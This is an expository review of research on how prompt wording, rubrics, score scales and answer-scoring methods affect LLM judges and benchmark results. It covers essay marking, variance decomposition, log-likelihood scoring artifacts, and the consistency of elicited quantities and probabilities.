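Two marking prompts can differ in more than their choice of words. One may include a rubric (a description of what each score requires), state how many students usually do well, or set the maximum mark at 10 instead of 5. A different mark after such a change may be justified, because the model may have new information or a different task. But anyone who writes a marking prompt has to decide on all these details as well as the wording, and each of them can change the mark.

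### Marking essays with 27 prompts

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. Human markers had already graded the essays on the usual percentage scale. The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

| Factor | Versions |
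|---|---|
| Criteria | No rubric; a summary of the grade boundaries; the full rubric |
| Calibration | Nothing about other marks; the usual spread of grades; the same plus a warning that models bunch their marks in the middle |
| Strategy | A mark straight away; separate assessments of substance, evidence and clarity before the mark; a grade band, with points for and against it, before the mark |

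Combining the three factors makes 27 prompts. Rubrics and grade distributions give the model new information, and the strategies change how it has to reach a mark, so the experiment can't show how much a synonym would affect the mark.

For each prompt, Corsi and colleagues calculated the root mean square error, a typical distance between the model's marks and the human ones. They then worked out how much of the variation in this error each factor explained. The last column below shows how much of the variation in individual marks, rather than in the error, all three factors explained together. A dash means no significant effect.

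| Model | Criteria | Calibration | Strategy | Share of variation in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | – | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 24% | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 35% | 0.4% |

For Gemini, the criteria explained 57% of the differences in error between prompts but only 1.5% of the variation in marks, most of which came from differences between the essays. The human marks in the full collection of 764 essays had a standard deviation of 10.1. If Gemini's marks had the same spread, 2.0% of their variance would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.4 marks. The larger percentages are rough because each is based on 27 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%.

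The gap between the best and worst set-ups was much larger. At one university the error ranged from 5.84 to 10.94 marks, while giving every essay the average mark would have given an error of 6.95. Corsi and colleagues suggest that a biased prompt may shift each essay's mark by only two or three, and that this adds up across a cohort. But shifting every mark by three can't change the error by more than three, so it can't explain a gap of 5.1. At all three universities the best and worst set-ups also used different models, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The researchers don't report a temperature or any repeated runs, so some of the gap may be noise.

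No version of the prompt was best at all three universities. The most accurate set-up included the full rubric at two universities and no rubric at the third. The least accurate set-up at one university also included the full rubric.

### Dividing up the spread in marks

Variance decomposition is a way to work out how much of the spread in a set of marks comes from each source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply a version from educational testing, called generalizability theory, to language models. Several models mark every essay under several wordings, more than once each. Every mark is then treated as a sum:

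mark = overall average + essay + wording + model + combinations + repetition.

The essay term measures how much an essay's quality raises or lowers its marks. The wording and model terms measure overall strictness. For example, a wording that lowers every mark by two may cause students near the pass mark to fail. The combination terms cover cases where a wording lowers marks only for certain essays or only with certain models. The repetition term covers the variation that remains when the essay, wording and model stay the same. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

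The percentages depend on how much the essays in the sample differ in quality. If essays contribute a variance of 100, wording 9 and repetition 1, wording accounts for 8% of the total. Among essays of similar quality, with a variance of only 9, the same wording effect would account for 47%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect in simulations, where a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% had a reliability coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. It is therefore safer to report the wording effect in marks as well as a percentage.

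Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the method to real ratings. Three judges decided whether 141 replies to risky requests were safe, under several wordings. These are the main sources of variance in the overall safety score:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item | 20.8% |
| Combination of judge and item | 16.7% |
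| Combination of judge and wording | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |

The tiny figure for wording alone means that no wording made the judges much stricter or more lenient as a group. But the 12.4% shows that wordings affected the judges differently. Wording can therefore still matter to someone who uses only one judge, because the scores will include its full effect on that judge.

### Why more repeats don't help

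The numbers in this example are invented. A model marks one essay at temperature zero. Across all the acceptable wordings of the prompt, its marks have a standard deviation of 3, or a variance of 9. Server noise adds a standard deviation of 1 when the same prompt is repeated. With n wordings and r calls for each,

variance of the average mark = 9/n + 1/(n × r).

| Wordings | Calls for each | Total calls | Variance | Standard deviation |
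|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging one call with each of ten wordings cuts the uncertainty by two thirds, while averaging ten calls with one wording barely reduces it. The repeated calls can also give false confidence because they would differ by only about one mark. An experimenter who knew nothing about other wordings would therefore estimate the uncertainty of their average at 0.3 marks, a tenth of the real figure.

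Kishore finds the same pattern in simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. The reliability of the rankings was 0.74 with a single call, 0.78 with five repeats, 0.84 with four wordings, and 0.88 with two wordings on each of two models. Kishore chose the variances used to generate the ratings, so these numbers illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real models.

Adding items doesn't fix the problem either. Messing had judges compare chatbot replies and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, those intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. The extra comparisons made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to that average.

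The number of wordings needed depends on how much the marks vary between wordings and how precise the result has to be. In the invented example, ten wordings give a standard deviation of 1, and it would take forty to reach 0.5. In practice, the experimenter also has to estimate the variation, which is hard to do from a few wordings. If four wordings produce marks with a standard deviation of 3, the usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 11.2. With ten wordings it runs from 2.1 to 5.5. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent.

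Averaging over wordings can't remove an error they all share. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the cheaper judges at temperature zero had reliabilities of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single call. But the best judge came closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other on only one of four essay sets.

### Changing only the numerical scale

A mark of 4 out of 5 and a mark of 8 out of 10 ought to express the same judgement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this by having GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales. The prompt always asked for one number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality, and only the two ends of the scale changed. The researchers then converted every score to a range from 0 to 100:

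converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

After conversion, 14.2% of scores on the other twelve scales differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this may be rounding, because whole-number scores on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart once converted. The differences also include an unknown amount of noise, because the researchers don't report repeating any prompt and GPT-5-mini reasoned before it answered, although they set the temperature to zero.

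The most extreme result came from further tests with narrow ranges, and noise can't explain it. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of scores were more than 10 points away from those on a 0–100 scale, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The judge wrote 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently treating it as the top mark, but 7.0 converts to 100 on the first scale and only 80 on the second. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 looks just as odd but changed scores little, because a judge that wrote 2.0 still gave the equivalent of 95.

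Kim and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that the model writes a score by choosing among tokens, and 7.0 is much more common than 7.2 in its training text. Telling the judge to give 7.2 to a perfect answer helped much more on mathematics problems than on open-ended requests. The share of scores that differed from the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests.

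The effect of an unusual scale varied widely between judge models. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models often had fewer of these shifts, but among three Qwen3 models the share rose with size, from 15.7% to 21.0%.

When GPT-5-mini scored eight models' answers on six scales, the models ranked in the same order on every scale. They were easy to tell apart, since models next to each other in the ranking differed by at least 1.8 points on the 0–5 scale. We can't conclude from this that closely matched models would keep their order.

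### Rubric order and score labels

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept a five-point scale but changed how the prompt presented it. The standard prompt described the scores from 1 up to 5. Other versions described them from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. Another added an example of an answer worth 5. Five judge models scored replies at temperature zero. The table shows how often their scores differed from those under the standard prompt on the largest dataset (2,780 replies).

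| Change | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores described from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 46.2% |
| Random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 28.0% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals i to v | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| Model answer added | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 36.5% |

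The model answer gives the judge new information, so score changes in that row don't indicate instability. The prompt changes in the other rows don't alter what any score means, but their figures probably overstate the prompt's effect. Each judge wrote feedback before its score, so server noise could change the feedback and then the score, and the researchers did not repeat the standard prompt to measure that noise.

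Most of the changes were small. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, or 1.2 points counting only the scores that changed. Accuracy sometimes improved, and the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ones rose from 0.567 to 0.584. Li, Dou and colleagues therefore suggest trying unconventional layouts. The gains were small and differed between judges, so a layout that helps one judge needs retesting on another.

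### Where rewording ends

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat typing errors, extra line breaks and swaps of about five synonyms as noise. They consider a judge unreliable if its scores change much after such edits. In their view, rephrasing whole sentences or reordering the rubric creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability test.

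Item response theory is the branch of educational testing from which Maia Polo and colleagues took their model. Here the text being scored takes the pupil's place and each version of the prompt acts as a test question. The probability that a text gets a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β(k)))),

where θ is the text's quality, β(k) is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β(k), but θ stays the same. Suppose θ is 1 and α is 2. If a synonym raises β(4) from 0.8 to 1.2, the chance of a score of 4 or more falls from 60% to 40%, although the text is no worse.

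Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature zero. For each version of the prompt, they measured how much estimated quality varied among texts with the same score, then checked whether this figure stayed stable across versions. They counted a relative variation of up to 0.10 as acceptable. The variation was 0.05 for GPT-4o when rating the relevance of summaries and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini when rating fluency. For judgements of images, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. No judge was acceptable on every criterion.

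This measure does not detect a shift that affects every score equally. If a synonym lowered scores of 5, 4 and 3 to 4, 3 and 2, the same texts would still be grouped together, so the variation would be zero and the judge could pass the test. Choi and colleagues also say that if a separate reliability figure is low, the model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this figure, too, depends on how much the scored texts differ in quality.

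The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether a score difference is noise or the new prompt measures something else. One of the synonym swaps replaced "consistent" with "coherent". In the same study's instructions for rating summaries, consistency means agreement with the facts in the article, and coherence means how well the sentences work together. The JudgeSense coherence templates differ in sentence structure but seem to mean the same thing.

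Choi and colleagues justify the distinction partly by noting that larger rephrasings substantially change models' output. This reasoning risks being circular, because if a large change in scores is enough to make a prompt a new instrument, no paraphrase can show that a judge is unstable.

Other researchers also use meaning to separate synonymous rewordings from larger changes, but they differ on what must stay the same. Kishore requires the same criteria and scale but allows changes to the order of the rubric and the output format. Messing requires the output format to stay the same too. A reasonable test is whether a careful human marker could justify giving a different mark because of the change. Adding a criterion clearly could justify one and listing the scores in reverse clearly couldn't, but swapping "correct" and "accurate" falls somewhere in between.

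Which prompts researchers count as equivalent can determine how much wording appears to matter. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing excluded a prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and found that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. Many replies to the excluded prompt were cut off, and including it with those replies marked wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Researchers should therefore decide which prompts count as equivalent before they see any scores, and publish the ones they exclude.

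## Benchmark accuracy: model instability or rigid scoring

The prompt that Messing excluded shows that the way answers are marked can change how much wording appears to matter. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that marking errors explain much of the sensitivity to wording reported on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They say that models mostly give equivalent answers to reworded prompts, but that marking programs fail to recognise some of them. Their case is strong for average accuracy, but in their own data, answers to individual questions change more than the averages suggest.

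### Early results

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. They found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. Mizrahi and colleagues then showed that paraphrasing instructions can change how models rank. On 15 of 25 tasks, switching between two of the paraphrases reversed the order of more pairs of models than it preserved. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. Researchers have since found that the largest gaps depend heavily on how they score the answers, and that paraphrasing alone usually moves average accuracy by a few points at most,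 though individual answers can change even when the average doesn't.

A marking problem may have affected some of the early results. When Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two words was longer, it got 4% of the questions right, but it got 70% when they put quotation marks around the words. Guessing would give about 50%, so a lack of ability can't explain the 4%. GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood the version without quotation marks, or it may have answered in a form that the marking script didn't accept.

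Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. When a reply had to begin with the exact answer, 24% of small format changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead compared the probabilities the model gave the permitted answers, only 11% did.

### How log-likelihood scoring can go wrong

Comparing probabilities in this way is known as log-likelihood scoring. The model doesn't write a reply. Instead, the program takes each permitted answer in turn and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

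log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer).

Likelihood-based scoring records the permitted answer with the highest probability under the model. If the permitted answers are the letters A to D, it picks the most likely of those four tokens, even when some other token is far more likely than all of them.

Suppose a model answers a question under two templates (the numbers are invented). The first template ends in "Answer:", and the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.80 and A 0.10. The second invites a full sentence, so the model gives "The" a probability of 0.95, A 0.02 and B 0.01. A may be ahead of B only because it is also an English word that can start a sentence. The program records A, although the model would have written "The correct answer is B" if allowed to continue.

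Hua and colleagues tested how much this matters with seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, greedy decoding and 12 templates per benchmark. The templates differed in wording, in how they labelled the options and in how they asked for the answer. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers first used log-likelihood scoring, then had the models write replies and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

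The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest score is probably a poor measure of what Gemma-2 knew, because choosing the same letter every time on a four-option test would also get about 25%.

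### Rankings under the 12 templates

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for K models is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. The value is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates. Log-likelihood scoring needs access to token probabilities, so those results cover only the four open models.

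| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of numbers are the fair comparison because they cover the same four models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50 when the judge marked the answers. It reached 0.90 only when the researchers added three commercial models, which were probably easier to tell apart from the others. The judge made the rankings more consistent on every benchmark, but the order of the small models on GPQA still depended heavily on the template.

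Marking by rules can be as stable as marking by a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can accept 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. The rank correlation was 0.96 with either the program or the judge. On NarrativeQA, the program counted the words that a reply shared with the correct answer. Using the judge instead raised the correlation to 0.87, from 0.59 according to the paper's table or 0.40 according to its text. This suggests that the low correlations come from rules that miss correct answers, and that well-designed rules can avoid them.

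The multiple-choice comparison changed both how answers were marked and whether models wrote them, because the judge marked written replies while log-likelihood scoring prevented the models from writing any. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) give some idea of how much the marking alone matters. They showed models the options, had them write an answer freely, and then matched that answer to an option in two ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73% when a language model did the matching and 59% when a simpler program compared the text and its approximate meaning.

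Although the simpler program reduced accuracy by 14 points, reordering the options changed the recorded answer to roughly three in ten questions with either method. Hanna and Feng did not test rewording, but their result shows that poor marking can lower a model's score without creating the instability, and that the instability can remain when the marking improves.

### Stable averages can hide changing answers

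To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. The human verdicts closely matched the judge's. But for only 73% of the questions were the answers under the 12 templates all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

These numbers are compatible with the tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge, because accuracy doesn't change if a rewording makes three answers wrong and three others right. Neither PromptSensiScore nor the human check detects switches from one wrong option to another.

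On the other hand, agreement across all 12 templates is a strict test. The kappa values from the same check allow an estimate of how often just two templates disagree. If a model's accuracy is a, then

share of questions that change = 2a(1 − a)(1 − kappa).

On ARC-Challenge, 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 mean that the result changes on about 4% of questions between two randomly chosen templates. On GPQA Diamond, kappa was 0.67, so the result can change on at most about 16% of questions, whatever the accuracy. A person who rewords a prompt once will therefore see far fewer changes than they might expect from the 52% figure. Some of those changes may be noise, since the researchers don't report repeating identical prompts, or may come from the new answer format, since the templates changed more than the wording.

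Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a form of variance decomposition to separate differences between questions from changes within them. Let p be the share of versions of a question that a model gets right, and let a again be its overall accuracy. Then

a(1 − a) = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p).

The last term is zero if no question switches between right and wrong across wordings. Suppose two models both average 80% on 100 questions. The first gets the same 80 right under every wording. The second always gets 60 right and gets the other 40 right under half the wordings. The total variance is 0.16 for both, but changes within questions contribute nothing for the first model and 0.10 for the second. Reporting only the average would make the two models look the same.

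Other studies have found this separation in practice. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) reports that, for Llama 3 70B on a clinical task, prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often paraphrasing them changed the answers. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four model families at temperature zero on three benchmarks with fixed answers. They converted all answers to a common set of letters, so an answer of "1" instead of "A" did not count as a change. On average, 94% of the paraphrased versions of a question got the model's most common answer to it.

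The judge may also add variation. When Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, the average scores hardly changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers was 2.0 points when Gemini marked them and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did. If both judges marked the same replies, the extra variation came from the judging. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own instructions. Hua and colleagues used the same judging instruction for every template on a benchmark, so their results don't show how much a different instruction would have changed the scores.

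### Rewording the questions

Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around each question. Rewording only the question is a useful complement because the requested answer format stays the same.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models at temperature zero. They had a language model reword the prompts by either replacing words with synonyms or changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The table shows the average drop in score for each benchmark, and Kendall's tau between the models' rankings on the original and reworded prompts.

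| Benchmark and scoring | Loss, synonyms | Loss, structure | Tau, synonyms | Tau, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: share of correct options | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD: word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100 | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA: a model checks clinical answers against doctors' criteria, out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

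Log-likelihood scoring can't have caused these losses, because the models wrote their answers. Noise probably didn't cause the MMLU losses either, since chance differences should largely average out over 15,858 questions.

But some of the synonym swaps made the questions harder or changed what they tested, although the researchers had told the model to preserve technical terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option went from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", and another option went from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student could reasonably hesitate over the new version. The 7.7 points therefore probably overstate the effect of true synonyms. The changes in sentence structure kept the original words, and their effect on MMLU was about a fifth as large.

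Faulty synonyms may also help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU. A model that doesn't know the name of a theory loses little when a synonym replaces it. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, scored 13% before the rewording, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring failed to recognize many of its answers.

Kostić and colleagues marked the same SQuAD answers in three ways, which allows a comparison of strict and lenient scoring. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered the exact-match score by 4.2 points, the word-overlap score by 3.4 and a score for similarity of meaning by 1.8. A point means something different on each scale, because the similarity score gives partial credit and started at an average of 92 out of 100, compared with 73 for exact matches. The similarity score fell by less than half as many points as the exact-match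 score, but by slightly more as a share of the points the models were already losing.

The rankings changed less than the researchers' description of leaderboards as "brittle" suggests. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that about 14 of those pairs swapped order. Some models still moved far enough to affect a buyer's choice. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD after the synonym swaps, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from fourteenth to ninth after the structural changes.

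Paraphrases that avoid such awkward substitutions seem to lower accuracy less. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways and took the largest drop in accuracy for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.4 points across the benchmarks, and six open models lost between 0 and 1.2. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered the same models' accuracy by 6 to 9 points. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points from paraphrasing. It ran with minimal reasoning, and the researchers sent each prompt only once, so they can't separate its sensitivity to wording from noise.

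They also report that a single kind of change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The changes include typing errors and stray characters as well as paraphrases. Any change of order counts, so rankings could change often but only slightly. With eight models, for example, swapping two neighbours would still leave Kendall's tau at 0.93.

Older models show the same contrast between rankings and individual answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased questions from six benchmarks five times each without changing the answer options. For 34 models, tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But on average, a model changed its answer across the six versions for between 15% and 30% of the questions.

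Rigid scoring can hide instability as well as exaggerate it. Four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, always between 22% and 27%, which would happen if the program recorded the same option for every question. That would make these models look perfectly consistent, so the averages probably understate how often the better models changed their answers.

Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions in training, so rewording removes an advantage. The effect seemed stronger on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, part of the loss comes from memorised questions rather than from marking errors or a general weakness with synonyms.

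### Opposite effects can cancel out

Averages can also hide the effects of different kinds of paraphrase. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed AUGMENT, which rewords prompts in five separate ways: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, using a formal style, and using African American English. They used it to test nine small and medium-sized models on MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social bias.

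Averaged across all five kinds of rewording, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by only 0.12% relative to the original, but it rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. The average would therefore mislead someone whose users all write formally. The effect on the larger Gemma3-12B also varied, in this case between MMLU subjects. Changing the voice reduced its accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised it on econometrics by 5.6%. These are relative changes on small sets of questions, so a few answers could produce them.

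The paraphrases are a weak point. Two people who checked the synonym versions agreed little better than chance on which were acceptable, with a kappa of 0.23 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.16 for DeepSeek's. Only 67% of the synonym versions and 43% of the changes of voice that the automatic filter accepted met the human standard. The AUGMENT results show convincingly that averages can hide opposite shifts, but they don't establish how large each shift would be with sound paraphrases.

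### What would settle the dispute

Hua and colleagues have shown that when templates lead to answers in different forms, rigid scoring can make a stable model's accuracy appear to vary by tens of points. Early results that relied on log-likelihood scoring or exact matching are therefore poor evidence of how much a model's answers depend on wording. But correct marking doesn't make every answer stable. In Hua and colleagues' own check, people marked the replies and still found changes on 27% of the questions.

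It is not yet clear how many of those changes come from wording alone. An experiment to find out would need to use paraphrases that people had checked beforehand and keep the answer options and requested format the same. It should run every version of each prompt more than once, then mark the same stored replies by fixed rules, by at least two judges and, for a sample, by hand. If rigid scoring is the main cause, hand-marked answers should match almost as often across wordings as across repeats of the same wording. If the models are unstable, those answers should still match clearly less often across wordings, probably mostly on the questions that are hardest for them.

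Some tasks can be scored without a judge or a program that interprets the reply. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which models turn a written theory into a computer program. Both versions of the prompt require the same strict output language, and the researchers run the resulting programs on fixed numerical tests. They chose this design partly in response to Hua and colleagues' warning. The same approach would work for ordinary programming questions worded in two ways, since a solution either passes the tests or fails them. With repeated prompts as a baseline, any difference beyond that baseline would have to come from the model's response to the wording.

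## Quantities and probabilities asked for in different words

A quantity such as a river's length has one correct value, so a program can check a model's answer without a judge, and a synonym in the question should not change that answer. Probabilities are harder to check because they often have no agreed correct value, but they have to obey the rules of arithmetic, which makes other tests possible.

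### One fact, three questions

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models for ten kinds of quantity, including city populations, mountain heights and the atomic numbers of elements. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and are now old. All ran with greedy decoding and without reasoning. Each item appeared in three wordings. For the Danube, they are:

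- "What is the length of the Danube river in km?"
- "How many kilometers long is the Danube river?"
- "Can you provide the length of the Danube river in kilometers?"

To measure how far apart the three answers were, the researchers divided their standard deviation σ by their mean μ:

coefficient of variation = σ / μ.

The spread is 0 for three identical answers and about 0.41 for answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. It generally shrank as models grew. Lehmann and colleagues present the spread for each model and quantity only in charts, with no average and no count of how often all three numbers matched, so their results support a trend with size but not a figure for the typical effect. Every model was most accurate on atomic numbers and least accurate on people's social media follower counts, which change all the time. The researchers don't discuss whether the answers were also steadiest where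 the models were most accurate, as one would expect.

Two rules in their program affect the measured spread. When a reply contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the truth. This stops it from mistaking the year in "In 2023, the population was..." for the population, but it can also hide disagreement between answers. When one wording produced no number and another did, the program entered 0 for the missing answer. Two answers of 1,000 and one missing answer give a coefficient of 0.71, which is higher than the coefficient for answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable number in 11% of cases on average, and in 48% for one of the quantities, so part of its spread may come from missing answers.

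Some of the wordings also differ in meaning. The three stadium questions ask for the seating capacity, the number of spectators the stadium can accommodate, and the number of seats. A stadium with standing room can accommodate more spectators than it has seats, so the three questions don't all have the same right answer. The river questions are much closer to synonyms.

The models also had to pick the larger of two items, again in three wordings. All three answers matched for most pairs, and larger models were more consistent. The choices often contradicted the numbers the models had given, apparently because the models favoured the more famous item or the one in a particular position. These contradictions were more common where the numbers varied more between wordings, especially in the largest models. A wide spread in the numbers may therefore be a useful sign that a model has not learned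 a fact well, and a user can measure it without knowing the right answer.

A model's estimate of the same quantity can change a great deal with the task. Mount Davis is 979 metres high. When asked directly for its height, Qwen3-32B answered 2,160 metres, but when it reasoned about which of two mountains was lower, it put the height at about 1,482 metres.

### A claim and its opposite

An elicited probability is one the model writes in its answer, such as "0.7", not the probability it assigns to a token. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested whether elicited probabilities for two opposite claims add up to 1.

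Their main experiment used three small open models at temperature zero: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model played a person updating an opinion. The prompt contained a claim, such as that a switch is on, along with the person's current probability and the probabilities reported by four other people. Half the prompts also included a record of what had actually happened. A second version of each prompt replaced the claim with its opposite, that the switch is off, and every probability p with 1 − p. If the two answers are q₀ and q₁, then

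δ = q₀ + q₁ − 1

should be zero.

As a control, Imel and Qi reworded each claim without changing its meaning or any of the numbers. The gap between opposite claims was two to ten times as large as the change from rewording. In a follow-up that sent greedy requests twice, the two answers always matched, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

Asking a model about a claim and its opposite is a stricter test than asking about two synonymous claims, because it exposes biases that synonyms don't. Suppose a model adds the same amount b to the probability p of whatever claim it is shown. It gives two synonymous claims p + b each, so it looks consistent. But it gives the claim and its opposite p + b and 1 − p + b, which add up to 1 + 2b. The test also depends less on judging whether two phrases are equivalent. For example, if a switch must be either on or off, the probabilities of the two states must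 add up to 1.

In an earlier experiment at temperature 0.2, Qwen's pairs added up to 1.18 on average. When Imel and Qi put the source evidence back into the same requests, the average sum fell to 0.89. A constant bias of 0.09 towards the displayed claim would explain the first result but not the second, so the cause must be more complicated.

The errors were also spread unevenly across the pairs. In the temperature-zero experiment, when the prompt included the record of what had happened, Qwen was exactly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs. Its average gap across all pairs was 0.17, so the other 73 must have been off by about 0.67 on average. An error that large means the model rated both outcomes as likely or both as unlikely.

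The second prompt has a different right answer, so a failure on this test is not wording sensitivity in the strict sense. The second prompt also changes the five probabilities the model has to take into account, whereas the paraphrase keeps them the same, so some of the larger gap may come from poor handling of those numbers. Difficulty with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation, because the main test used pairs such as "red" and "blue". Replacing "blue" with "not red" increased the gap for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma.

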